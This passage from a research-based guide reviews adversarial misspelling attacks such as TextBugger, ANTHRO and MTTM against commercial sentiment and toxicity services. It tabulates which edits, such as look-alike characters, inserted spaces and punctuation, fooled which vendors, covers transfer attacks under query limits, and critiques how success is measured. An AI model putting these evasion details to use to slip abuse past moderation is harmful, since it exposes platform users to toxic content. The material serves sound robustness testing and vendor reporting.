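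| Short film reviews | CNN | 25.3% | 28.2% | 21.0% | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| Short film reviews | LSTM | 21.9% | 17.7% | 22.5% | 18.7% | 16.5% |

The next one covers toxicity in Wikipedia comments. For this test, they trained the IBM and fastText classifiers themselves.

| Model used for the search | Perspective | IBM | fastText | Aylien | ParallelDots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 38.1% | 32.2% | 29.0% | 49.7% | 54.3% |
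| CNN | 26.4% | 27.1% | 25.7% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| LSTM | 23.1% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% | 28.1% |

The transfer rate averages about 24% across the four cloud sentiment services, whereas searching directly on each service flipped at least 70% of reviews. A low transfer rate is therefore poor evidence that a service is robust. But an attacker who posts many messages may be satisfied if one in four gets through, and can achieve that without searching on the service. Li and colleagues point out that attackers can use transfer even when a service limits their calls.

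Some of these figures may be unreliable. Two of IBM's three results on long reviews are identical to those for the researchers' own LSTM, which may be a copying error. The researchers also don't say whether the transfer test left out texts that a service already misclassified. This could matter a great deal, because Microsoft's service misclassified 32.5% of the unaltered short reviews, and its highest transfer rate was only 39.5%. Perspective's results are more convincing because it classified 98.7% of the original comments correctly. A tester can avoid this problem by sending each unaltered text to the service first, which makes two queries per example.

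Adversarial examples seem to transfer better between similar models. Gao and colleagues made examples on one word-based LSTM and tried them on others, some of which had different word vectors. Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. All these models would have failed to recognise the misspelt words in the same way. A customer can't know how closely a local model resembles a commercial one, but an open classifier for the same task and language is a reasonable place to start.

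A tester should find more faults by using several local models. On Microsoft's service, the three models had transfer rates of 39.5%, 28.2% and 17.7% for short reviews. If their successes were independent, at least one of the three examples would work for about 64% of reviews. The real figure would probably be lower, because some reviews are easy to flip whichever model the tester uses.

### Reporting faults to the vendor

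Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the faults in the next version. The paper gives no dates or details of the fixes, so this reply is not evidence that later versions resist the same edits.

A useful report contains a few examples of each kind of failure, with the seed text, the altered text and the service's full response to both. It should also give the date, the model version and any threshold the customer used. The tester should save the original responses, especially if the vendor updates its model without notice, because the vendor's staff may get a different score for the same text. Mild insults are usually enough to demonstrate a fault, and they spare readers stronger abuse. The tester should agree with the vendor on how long to wait before publishing examples that still work.

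## Deciding what counts as a failure and measuring it

A changed label is a fault in the service only if people would still give the text its original label. A sentiment service should change its label to positive when an edit turns "terrible" into "terrific", and a toxicity service does little harm if it lets through an insult that an edit has made unreadable. Testers therefore need to measure how often their edits change the service's label and how often people would still give the edited text its original label. The second measurement requires human readers, but using them is slow and expensive, so researchers often use automatic measures instead.

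### Automatic checks

The simplest measures, such as edit distance and the share of words changed, count the changes. Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number that appear in at least one, so identical texts score 1. The table applies all three measures to "The plot is dull and the acting is terrible", which has nine words, seven of them distinct ignoring capitalization.

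| "terrible" becomes | Edit distance | Words changed | Jaccard overlap | Meaning kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrilbe | 2 | 1 of 9 | 0.75 | Yes |
| ter rible | 1 | 1 of 9 | 0.67 | Yes |
| t e r r i b l e | 7 | 1 of 9 | 0.46 | Yes |
| terrific | 3 | 1 of 9 | 0.75 | No |

"Terrific" is closer to "terrible" than "t e r r i b l e" is by edit distance and Jaccard overlap, even though it reverses the opinion. Any limit on the number of edits also has to suit the length of the text. Li and colleagues report that for two of their models, almost 80% of the long film reviews altered by TextBugger were within 25 edits of the original. That many edits would change a 216-word review only slightly but would make a one-line insult unreadable.

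To compare meaning, TextBugger uses cosine similarity. A language model called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns each text into a vector, and the program measures how closely the two vectors, p and q, point in the same direction:

similarity = (p · q) ÷ (length of p × length of q)

Here p · q means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Almost 90% of TextBugger's texts scored at least 0.9, above its minimum of 0.8.

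Le and colleagues, who built ANTHRO, object that this check suits only attacks that replace words or sentences. Encoders are trained mostly on correctly spelt text, so a spelling like "mor0ns" is unlike anything in their training data, and its vector is a poor indicator of whether people can read it. A misspelling can also disrupt the encoder's tokenizer, just as it disrupts the classifier's.

Figures for a different encoder in *Prototype Transformer* (2026) support the objection. Sentence pairs that differed by a typo of about one character had an average similarity of 0.78. Pairs that differed by a synonym averaged 0.83, although the synonyms changed almost six characters. Pairs with variant spellings, such as "color" and "colour", averaged 0.96, presumably because the encoder had learned both. In an example from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*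 (2021), two sentences about a bird on a branch had a reference similarity of 4.2 out of 5. A model estimated 3.5 when one sentence contained the typo "witner" and the other "brnach".

Cosine similarity can also be too high. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) explains that many encoders learn by predicting text from its context. "Good" and "bad" occur in the same contexts, so sentences with opposite meanings can have similar vectors. This is probably worse for long texts, because changing one word has little effect on the vector for a whole review.

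A limit of 0.8 may therefore reject readable misspellings and accept reversals of meaning. A tester can still screen texts automatically by capping the number of edits per word and using a dictionary to catch edits that produce a different real word, then have people read the remaining texts.

### What readers made of the altered texts

Li and colleagues recruited 297 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 500 original and 500 altered texts, taken from long film reviews and Wikipedia comments, and to mark any words that looked wrong. In 3,177 annotations, the workers gave the correct label to 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the altered ones. They noticed 30.1% of the edits that TextBugger had added and 38.0% of the errors already in the texts.

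If about half the annotations were of altered texts, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.6-point gap runs from roughly −1 to +2 points, so the edits misled few readers. But the reviews averaged 216 words and the comments 55, and TextBugger usually changed at most about a tenth of the words. A reader who couldn't make out one word could judge the text from the rest, so the result is weaker evidence about a short insult that depends on the altered word. The workers found replacements of whole words the hardest edits to spot and added spaces the easiest. Since some of the edits were whole-word replacements, the workers probably noticed more than 30.1% of the misspellings.

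For MTTM, Wang and colleagues had two annotators rate 1,100 altered messages, 100 for each kind of change. On a scale from 1 to 5, the messages averaged 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism, meaning how plausible it was that a real user would write that way. The annotators rated toxicity without seeing the original messages, which was sensible because someone who has just read "idiot" can easily recognize it in "idoit".

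The averages cover all eleven kinds of change, including translation and abbreviation, and could hide a low rating for one of them. If one kind had averaged only 2 for toxicity and the other ten 4.76, the overall average would still be 4.51. The paper also gives no separate rating for the unaltered messages, so it doesn't show whether the changes made the messages seem less toxic.

Le and colleagues' comparison of ANTHRO with TextBugger used toxic comments that both attacks had altered enough to fool BERT. People saw each original with its two altered versions and judged, in separate tasks, which version better kept the meaning and which was more likely to have been written by a person. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and 1 means that everyone preferred ANTHRO.

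| Judges | Meaning | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Professional annotators | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Each score seems to be based on only about 50 judgements, but all four are clearly above 0.5. The paper's claim that ANTHRO is over 50% better at preserving meaning comes from comparing these scores with 0.5. It doesn't mean that 50% more of ANTHRO's texts were readable, and the preferred version may still have lost some of the insult.

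Readers have scrutinized many attacks much less. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, report that HotFlip's evaluation used three people and DeepWordBug's used none. In their study of 378 people, readers correctly labeled 89% of original texts but only 72% of altered ones. All nine attacks in that study replace whole words, so the drop doesn't apply to misspellings. The researchers left out character-level attacks because people notice such edits easily and spelling checkers can reverse them.

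### How far the critique of synonym attacks applies

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued that lenient checks had inflated the success rates of published attacks. They studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms. In one review, for example, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling". People rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, below the 4 that the researchers thought necessary.

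"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" raised TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.9 for each replaced word and 0.98 for the sentence, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95%, depending on the dataset, to 5–15%.

This collapse is weak evidence about misspellings, which Morris and colleagues didn't test. They note that character-level attacks preserve meaning as long as readers can correct the spelling, and aren't meant to be grammatical. Most of the collapse also came from the limit on word similarity. Without it, the success rate was between 53% and 87%. That limit compares the vectors of two known words, so it has no obvious equivalent for "terrilbe". A sentence-similarity limit of 0.98 would probably reject many readable misspellings.

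Their advice on method does apply. Asking people whether two texts are "similar" inflates the ratings, because texts that share most of their words look similar even if they mean different things. It is better to ask whether the change preserves the meaning. Comparing attacks also requires holding them to the same limits. The TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, but GeneticAttack did slightly better when both had to meet the same standard.

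*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) put TextBugger through a strict filter, which cut its success rate on short film reviews from 88% to 9%. Across all the attacks, the filter removed 60–80% of examples before anyone read them, because they failed to fool two other models or had too many altered words. The drop therefore doesn't measure how many of the misspelt texts people couldn't read. Annotators agreed with each other much more about TextBugger's texts (0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about those from the four other word-level attacks (0.20 to 0.24).

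### A reading check for a small test

A tester who has people check altered texts can borrow methods from these studies. Dyrmishi and colleagues mixed original and altered texts and made sure nobody labelled both versions of the same text. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), a study of reading-comprehension models, had two people check each of 210 altered texts and a third settle disagreements. These checkers judged 86% of the texts valid. For *Adversarial GLUE*, workers first had to get at least 85% of a set of practice examples right.

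The main question for readers should be the one used to collect the original labels, such as whether the comment is toxic. Readers can also write out the altered word, which shows whether they recognised it or guessed the tone from the rest of the comment.

The original texts are an essential control because people often disagree about toxicity even when the spelling is perfect. If readers disagree with the labels on 8% of the original texts and 10% of the altered ones, the edits account for only about two percentage points of the disagreement.

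### Success rate and accuracy under attack

Two figures summarise most tests:

attack success rate = correctly classified texts whose label the edits flip ÷ texts classified correctly before the edits

accuracy under attack = texts still classified correctly after the edits ÷ all texts

Suppose a tester has 100 toxic comments and the service catches 90 of them. The tester then finds edits that hide 54 of those 90. The success rate is 54 ÷ 90, or 60%. The service still catches 36 of the 100 comments, so accuracy under attack is 36%. The ten comments missed from the start lower the accuracy but don't affect the success rate, because they didn't need an edit to go undetected.

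Now suppose that annotators reject nine of the 54 altered comments as unreadable. Only 45 successes remain, so the success rate falls to 45 ÷ 90, or 50%. Herel and colleagues call this corrected figure the "real" attack success rate. Accuracy under attack rises to 45%, because the tester hasn't found a readable way to hide those nine comments.

The correction may make the service look more robust than it is. A search stops at the first edit that works, and a different edit might have hidden the same comment while keeping it readable. The tester should continue the search on the nine rejected comments.

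A fixed list of altered texts needs a different correction. Annotators should check every altered text, including those the service still caught, and the tester should exclude the unreadable ones from both the numerator and the denominator. Otherwise, unreadable texts that the service caught will make it look more robust than it is.

MTTM reports an error finding rate, which is the number of misclassified test cases divided by the total number of test cases. When each seed text produces several test cases, this rate can differ from the success rate, the share of seed texts with at least one misclassified version. Suppose 90 comments each have six altered versions and the service misses 162 of the 540, for an error finding rate of 30%. If all the misses come from 27 comments, an attacker who can try all six versions would get 30% of the comments past the service. If the misses include at least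 one version of every comment, the same attacker would get all of them through.

### Comparisons that mislead

Attack success rates for different services are often measured on different seed texts, because each rate covers only the texts that the service caught before any edits. Suppose one service catches 90 of 100 comments and edits hide 45 of them, while another catches 50 and edits hide 20. The attack success rate is lower for the second service, 40% against 50%, but that service catches only 30 of the edited comments, while the first catches 45. In MTTM's tests on abuse, Baidu's service caught 985 of 1,515 original messages and Huawei's caught 598. The messages Huawei's service caught were probably the more blatant ones, which may also be harder to disguise. A fair comparison includes accuracy under attack for all the texts, plus success rates for the texts that both services caught.

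The threshold matters just as much. Li and colleagues treated a toxicity score of 22% from Perspective as 78% non-toxic, which implies a threshold of 0.5. An edit that lowers a score from 0.92 to 0.60 fails at that threshold but succeeds at Talk's default of 0.8. A customer should test at the threshold the site will use and keep the raw scores to recalculate the results for other thresholds. A score of 0.8 from one vendor may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. To compare vendors, a tester can set each one's threshold so that every classifier flags the same share of harmless texts, say 5%.

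A success rate is also hard to interpret without a random-edit baseline. If a search hides 60% of comments and random misspellings hide 5%, the service is mainly vulnerable to deliberate attacks. If random misspellings hide 50%, ordinary typos will cause trouble too. The random edits should change as many words as the search does. They should also be tried as many times, which was not the case in Li and colleagues' tests.

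Differences found in small tests may be due to chance. With 90 seed texts, a success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%. If a second service has a rate of 60% on 90 different texts, the ten-point gap has an interval of about −4 to +24 points, so the two services may be equally robust. The tester would need about 390 seed texts per service to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

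Sending both services the same altered texts makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, of 90 edited comments, both services miss 42, only the first misses another 12, and only the second misses another 3. The rates are again 60% and 50%, but the interval for the gap is now about 2 to 18 points. Extra versions of the same comment add less information than new comments, because a service that misses one version is more likely to miss the others. The 540 cases in the earlier example come from only 90 comments.

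The tester should separately count how many harmless comments the service flags before and after the edits. A service that flagged every odd spelling would reduce the edits' success rate to 0%, but it would also flag harmless comments with odd spellings.

Suppose a service flags 5% of harmless comments before they are edited and 30% afterwards, and still catches 45% of the edited toxic ones. If 2,000 edited comments include 100 toxic ones, the service would catch 45 of those and wrongly flag 570 of the 1,900 harmless comments.

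## How cloud sentiment services compare

In the widest comparison of cloud sentiment services, Li and colleagues ran TextBugger against nine online services and Facebook's free fastText classifier in 2018. The attack flipped the sentiment label of at least 65% of reviews on each. Later tests cover fewer vendors and rank them differently. Microsoft's service was among the easiest to fool in 2018, but it did best of the three services in a 2019 test of ordinary typos.

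### Four large vendors in 2018

Li and colleagues used long film reviews from IMDB, averaging 216 words, and short ones from Rotten Tomatoes, averaging 32. The table shows the results for the four largest vendors, before any spelling correction. The last column, which isn't in the paper, is the original accuracy multiplied by the share of reviews that the attack failed to flip.

| Service | Reviews | Original accuracy | Attack success rate | Words changed | Accuracy under attack (estimate) |
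|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Long | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 25.5% |
| IBM | Long | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Microsoft | Long | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 0% |
| Amazon | Long | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Google | Short | 76.7% | 86.9% | 3.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | Short | 84.0% | 98.8% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Microsoft | Short | 67.5% | 96.8% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Amazon | Short | 73.9% | 95.7% | 4.8% | 3.2% |

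The estimates assume that the success rates cover only reviews the service had classified correctly before the attack. They would change little if reviews it already had wrong also counted as successes: Google's figures would be 30% and 13%, and the others would rise by about one percentage point at most. Google's service was the most resistant on both collections, but it still classified only a quarter of the long reviews correctly after the attack.

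Microsoft and Amazon both reached 100% on long reviews, so the success rate can't separate them. The share of words changed can. TextBugger altered about 12 words in the average long review to fool Microsoft's service, but fewer than three to fool Amazon's. If the attack had been limited to five words per review, Microsoft would probably have looked much the stronger of the two. (The paper's text gives 7% of words for Microsoft on short reviews, where its table has 4.2%. The table's figure works out at little more than one word per review.)

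Google's 1.9% is harder to interpret because the average may cover only successful attacks. That would leave out the 30% of reviews whose classification never flipped, which might have needed many more changes.

In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer called a film "terrible" and its script "really weak", and Amazon's service rated the review negative with 100% confidence. After TextBugger put look-alike characters into "unfortunately" and "terrible" and split "weak" into "wea k", the service rated the review positive with 89% confidence.

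Google and IBM returned scores from −1 to 1, and Li and colleagues counted any score below zero as negative and any score above it as positive. A review that moved from −0.1 to 0.1 would have counted as flipped. A shop that treats scores near zero as neutral would see fewer complaints classified as praise, but some would still be classified as neutral. The attack pushed scores in the positive direction, so the results provide little evidence of how easily a misspelling turns praise into a complaint.

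The tables don't give the number of reviews behind each percentage, but it was probably small. An attack on IBM's service took 99 seconds per long review, so attacking all 25,000 test reviews one at a time would have taken about a month. If each service received 100 reviews, Google's 70.1% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, which still leaves it well below the other three. The differences between 95.7%, 96.8% and 98.8% on the short reviews could be due to chance.

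### The order depends on the reviews and the attack

The next table gives success rates against all ten services and models, including those for DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells the most influential words without trying alternatives.

| Service or model | TextBugger, long | TextBugger, short | DeepWordBug, long | DeepWordBug, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mashape | 65.7% | 94.8% | 31.1% | 73.6% |
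| Google | 70.1% | 86.9% | 43.6% | 67.3% |
| fastText | 85.4% | 65.5% | 67.0% | 37.0% |
| Aylien | 90.0% | 94.1% | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| ParallelDots | 92.0% | 91.7% | 79.6% | 76.6% |
| TheySay | 94.3% | 90.2% | 9.5% | 56.3% |
| IBM | 97.1% | 98.8% | 34.5% | 70.8% |
| TextProcessing | 97.2% | 87.0% | 57.3% | 38.1% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 96.8% | 56.3% | 71.3% |
| Amazon | 100% | 95.7% | 68.1% | 69.1% |

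Of the ten services, Mashape's resisted TextBugger best on long reviews but ranked seventh on short ones. TextBugger's success rate against FastText fell from 85.4% on long reviews to 65.5% on short ones, where FastText ranked first for resistance. The long-review and short-review rankings have a correlation of about 0.5, which could be chance with only ten services. A customer who chose a vendor from the long-review results could easily have chosen the wrong one for short reviews.

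Length may not be the cause, because when Li and colleagues sorted texts of up to 200 words by length, it had little effect on the attack's success rate against Google, IBM or Microsoft. More of the short reviews may already have been close to the boundary between positive and negative, since all four large vendors were less accurate on them before any edits.

Changing the attack changes the comparison just as much. On long reviews, IBM's service looks more robust than Google's against DeepWordBug (34.5% of reviews flipped, against 43.6%) but far less robust against TextBugger. TheySay is the most extreme case, with 9.5% of long reviews flipped by DeepWordBug and 94.3% by TextBugger. Some of that gap comes from TextBugger's word replacements, which DeepWordBug lacks. The rest presumably comes from TextBugger trying several edits per word and keeping the best.

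The 2018 results support the broad conclusion that every service was easy to fool for someone willing to search, but they only weakly support a ranking. Google's second place with TextBugger on both collections is the most consistent result in the table, but it doesn't hold for DeepWordBug.

### Which edits worked on which service

TextBugger keeps the most damaging edit for each word, so the edits it used most show what each service handled worst. It mostly added a space inside a word against Microsoft and Amazon, and mostly substituted a look-alike character or one from a neighbouring key against IBM and fastText. It generally used deletions and whole-word replacements less than the other edits on these services.

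Li and colleagues suggest that substitutions work well because they produce strings that people rarely type by accident. Swapped, missing and extra characters are common typing errors, so a model trained on a lot of online text may have learned vectors for some of those misspellings, but it is much less likely to have one for "terrib1e".

This is plausible for IBM and fastText, but it doesn't explain why inserting spaces worked better against Microsoft and Amazon. Perhaps those two services converted digits back to letters, or had seen enough look-alikes in training. Unlike the other edits, a space can also split a word into two fragments that each look like an ordinary short word. Nobody outside the companies can tell which explanation is right without access to the models.

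The researchers also noticed that capital letters affected both their own models and the online services. Changing "no" to "No" helped flip the classification of one review on one of their own models.

These differences are another reason for a test list to include similar numbers of each kind of change. In 2018, a list of mostly split words would have been unfair to Microsoft and Amazon, and a list of look-alikes unfair to IBM.

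### Ordinary typos and added links

TextBugger searched for effective alterations separately on each service, so no two vendors received the same altered texts. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) made a fairer comparison by running the same tests on the paid sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019. They used CheckList, a method they introduced for checking language software with many small tests, each of a single behaviour. Results from April 2020 were similar.

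Several tests took tweets about airlines and changed a detail that shouldn't affect the sentiment. A service failed on a tweet if its label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1, so tiny shifts across a threshold didn't count. The table gives the failure rates for the services and for BERT and RoBERTa models that the researchers had trained on film reviews.

| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
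|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring characters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Random link or username added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Neutral words replaced | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Place name replaced | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |

Swapping two adjacent letters, as in "thakns" for "thanks", changed about one label in ten on Google's and Amazon's services and about half as many on Microsoft's. Every figure in the first two rows is a multiple of 0.2%, which fits a sample of 500 tweets. If the sample was that size, the gap between Google and Amazon on typos is a single tweet, but the 4.6-point gap between Google and Microsoft is probably not due to chance.

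These rates are high for such a small change. The typo often fell on a word unrelated to the opinion, such as the airline's username, and nobody had searched for a damaging typo. But a single typo matters more in a short text like a tweet.

Adding a meaningless link or username did more harm than a typo on all three services, and it changed a quarter of the labels on Amazon's. Testers should report this separately because it isn't a character-level change. It matters to anyone who classifies social media posts, where links and usernames are common.

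The tweets had no human labels, so a failure means only that the service was inconsistent. The typo may sometimes have turned a wrong answer into a right one, so a 10% failure rate is not the same as a 10% attack success rate.

Microsoft's good result is consistent with its bad one in 2018, because Ribeiro and colleagues made one random change per tweet, while Li and colleagues searched for damaging changes.

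Ribeiro worked at Microsoft Research, which readers may want to know when Microsoft's service scores better than its competitors. But the tests are public, and they also exposed many faults in Microsoft's service. Members of Microsoft's sentiment team spent about five hours writing their own tests with the researchers' help and found many bugs they hadn't known about.

Some of the sentiment services' worst failures in 2020 involved no misspelling, so a comparison that looked only at spelling would have missed them. Sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should have been rated positive or neutral, but Microsoft's and Amazon's services failed on them every time and Google's failed 90.4% of the time.

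### Later tests of Google's service

Since 2018, researchers have published more attacks on Google's sentiment service than on its rivals, though these attacks don't show a trend. Le and colleagues attacked it with ANTHRO, their collection of respellings that people had actually written. The attack flipped the service's classification of 80% of the texts it had originally classified correctly. When TextBugger's edits were also available, the figure rose to 86%.

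These rates are in the same range as TextBugger's 70.1% and 86.9%, which suggests that an attacker didn't need invented spellings. The texts were different, though, so the exact numbers can't be compared closely. Capitals may have helped again, since ANTHRO includes respellings such as "democRATs" and Le and colleagues point out that Google's service is case-sensitive.

Those results come from searching for the best respelling of each important word. The CrypText system from Le and colleagues instead replaces randomly chosen words, and the service's accuracy fell in that test too.

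The studies from 2018, 2019 and 2022 may all have tested much the same Google model. Google Cloud's *Natural Language release notes* record an update to sentiment analysis in August 2017, then additional languages, but no new sentiment model until August 2023. Google may have made smaller, unannounced changes, but nothing in the notes suggests that the studies tested three different generations of the service. Their agreement that it was vulnerable is weaker evidence if they all attacked the same model.

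The most recent test, *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used 100 Yelp reviews of local businesses to attack the sentiment services of Google and the Chinese cloud company Alibaba. It ran TextBugger as a baseline, with at most 100 queries per review. The paper's own attack, also called SEP-Attack, replaces words with synonyms. It prepares its texts on four other models and then sends the service no more than ten of them.

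| Attack | Query limit | Google | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 100 | 17.5% | 56.5% |
| SEP-Attack (synonyms) | 10 | 75.3% | 64.1% |

The reported percentages are consistent with Google's service classifying 97 of the 100 reviews correctly before the attack and Alibaba's classifying 92. If those counts are right, Google's service still classified about 80 reviews correctly after TextBugger, and Alibaba's about 40. Against synonym substitution, Google's service does slightly worse than Alibaba's, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

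TextBugger's success rate on Google fell from 70.1% in 2018 to 17.5%, but much of the drop is more likely due to the query limit, which must have cut many searches short, than to a more robust service. Liu and colleagues also ran TextBugger on long IMDB reviews with their own models under the same limit, and it flipped only 16.4% on an LSTM. In 2018, Li and colleagues had flipped 86.7% on their own LSTM, with full access and no such limit.

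The reviews also differed, and the paper doesn't say which version of Google's service it tested. The 17.5% is still a rough guide to what an attacker achieves with TextBugger and a small budget, but it doesn't measure progress.

### What the vendors sell now

All four large vendors still offer sentiment analysis in 2026, but the models behind it have changed or can't be identified.

Google's service has changed the most. In August 2023, Google released a preview of version 2, which uses a model based on PaLM, its 2022 large language model, for sentiment analysis. The release notes list nothing newer as of August 2026, and Google Cloud's programming reference, *Package google.cloud.language.v2*, still documents the sentiment function. The attacks from 2018 to 2022 came before this model, so customers can't rely on them as evidence that version 2 is either vulnerable or robust.

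When Li and colleagues tested Microsoft's service in 2018, it returned a single number between 0 and 1, and they counted anything below 0.5 as negative. It now returns separate probabilities for positive, negative and neutral. Microsoft will retire sentiment analysis on 31 March 2029, according to its documentation for China, so a company that would need a year or two to build around it should probably choose another service.

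AWS still lists sentiment analysis among the features of Comprehend. It closed three other Comprehend features, including topic modelling, to new customers on 30 April 2026, but AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* says that this doesn't affect the rest. IBM still sells Watson Natural Language Understanding, which includes sentiment analysis. IBM describes its technology as deep learning and Amazon describes its own as machine learning, but customers can't tell from these descriptions whether either company has replaced its 2018 model.

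No known test published in 2025 or 2026 runs the same misspelt texts through all four of these services. The closest is still the CheckList comparison from 2019 and 2020, which left out IBM, so anyone choosing between the vendors today needs new measurements.

The typo test is easy to repeat because Ribeiro and colleagues published their code. Testing 500 of a shop's own reviews takes 1,000 queries per service. If the shop already knows the right label for each review, it can also count how many answers the typos change from right to wrong, which CheckList did not do. It could then add a small TextBugger search, with the same query limit for every vendor.

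## How toxicity and moderation services compare

No known test shows which current commercial toxicity service best resists misspelling. Researchers compared several vendors on altered texts in 2018 and 2023, and a larger 2025 audit compared five services on hate speech with its original spelling. The rankings in these studies depend heavily on the language, the texts and the threshold, and several of the products have since changed.

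### Three toxicity services in 2018

Li and colleagues ran TextBugger and DeepWordBug on Wikipedia comments, using three finished services and two classifiers that they had trained themselves.

| Service or model | Original accuracy | DeepWordBug success rate | TextBugger success rate | Words TextBugger changed | Toxic comments still caught after TextBugger (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 98.7% | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 39–40% |
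| Aylien | 74.5% | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% | 15–32% |
| ParallelDots | 72.4% | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% | 8–18% |
| IBM, trained by the researchers | 85.3% | 9.1% | 61.8% | 7.0% | 27–38% |
| fastText, trained by the researchers | 84.3% | 31.8% | 58.2% | 5.7% | 29–42% |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives a range for how many of the toxic comments each service caught. The accuracy figures don't show this because half the comments in the collection were harmless. The low end of each range assumes that every original error was a missed toxic comment, and the high end assumes that every original error was a false alarm. Perspective caught more toxic comments than Aylien or ParallelDots under either assumption. The three services ranked in the same order under both attacks, unlike the sentiment services in the same study.

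Perspective probably had an advantage, though. The comments came from a public competition that Jigsaw had run, so Jigsaw may have trained Perspective on some of them or on very similar ones. That would help explain its 98.7% accuracy, but TextBugger still hid 60% of the comments from it.

The IBM and fastText tools built a classifier from the customer's own examples, and Li and colleagues trained both on 80% of the same collection. Their results therefore don't measure any vendor's finished product, and a customer with different training data could have got quite different results. As with the sentiment services, the results also depended on the attack. DeepWordBug flipped only 9.1% of the IBM model's labels, while TextBugger flipped 61.8%.

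The figure of 32% of words changed for Aylien looks odd, because it would mean about 18 altered words in an average comment of 55, compared with two to four for the other services. It could be a misprint for 3.2%, since TextBugger needed to change only 1.4% and 3.5% of words to fool Aylien's sentiment service. If the figure is right, Aylien's toxicity service was much harder to fool than the attack's success rate suggests, and many of the altered comments may have been hard to read.

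### Error rates by type of change

Wang and colleagues used their MTTM program to test Perspective and the moderation services of two Chinese companies, Baidu and Huawei. The table gives the error rates for abusive messages. The second column shows results for an open BERT model trained to detect hate speech, which they tested for comparison.

| Change | Perspective | Open BERT model | Baidu | Huawei |
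|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike character | 19.4% | 91.2% | 28.0% | 75.9% |
| Character split in two (W → VV) | 30.9% | 53.1% | 16.3% | 52.7% |
| Punctuation inserted | 57.1% | 88.9% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Ordinary character inserted or repeated | 72.7% | 88.9% | 12.1% | 56.2% |
| Character masked with an asterisk | 50.8% | 88.9% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Characters swapped | 64.3% | 66.2% | 10.2% | 54.8% |
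| Word replaced by one that sounds similar | 73.4% | 85.6% | 26.8% | 77.4% |
| Space inserted in a word | 68.2% | 85.6% | 0% | 0% |

Stray punctuation made Perspective miss 57.1% of the messages it had previously caught, while Huawei missed hardly any and Baidu missed none. Spaces inside words made Perspective miss 68.2% of the messages it had caught, and the other two services missed none.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to rules that clean up the text before the model classifies it. They cite a Baidu patent that describes removing characters such as "*", "%" and "#" and converting decorative characters to normal ones. The patent doesn't prove that the service works this way, but the results for asterisks are consistent with it. Deleting asterisks repairs a word that has an extra one but can't restore a character that an asterisk has replaced. Baidu's error rate was 0% for inserted punctuation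 and 19.8% for masking, while Huawei's was 2.2% and 50.3%.

A service with a zero in the table can still miss abuse. Adding spaces hid none of the messages that Huawei's service had flagged, but the service had flagged only 598 of 1,515, so it still missed about 61% of the abuse. The next table estimates the share of all the original messages that each service would catch after two of the changes, assuming that every flagged message produced one altered version.

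| | Perspective | Baidu | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before any changes | 80% | 65% | 39% |
| Caught with look-alike characters | 64% | 47% | 10% |
| Caught with spaces inside words | 25% | 65% | 39% |

Perspective would catch the most messages containing look-alikes and the fewest containing split words.

### English and Chinese messages

The table probably compares two languages as well as three services. Wang and colleagues don't list which messages each service received, but the counts differ. Perspective and the open BERT model both started with 1,633 abusive messages, while Baidu and Huawei started with 1,515. For pornography, Perspective received 537 messages, the same number as in the study's English collection. So Perspective's messages appear to have been in English and the other two services' in Chinese.

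Baidu's and Huawei's perfect results against inserted spaces may come from a simple rule that Jigsaw couldn't have used. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a service can delete every space from a Chinese message and lose almost nothing. Deleting the spaces from an English message would run all the words together, which is itself an effective way to fool some classifiers.

The look-alike test also differed by language. In English, MTTM replaced letters with similar-looking ones from the Greek and German alphabets. Ordinary English rarely contains these, so a service can map many of them back to plain letters. In Chinese, MTTM replaced characters with similar-looking ones from a list of 3,000 common characters. A clean-up rule can't easily reverse this, because both the original and the replacement are normal in Chinese text. Perspective's 19.4% and Huawei's 75.9% therefore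 measure resistance to rather different changes.

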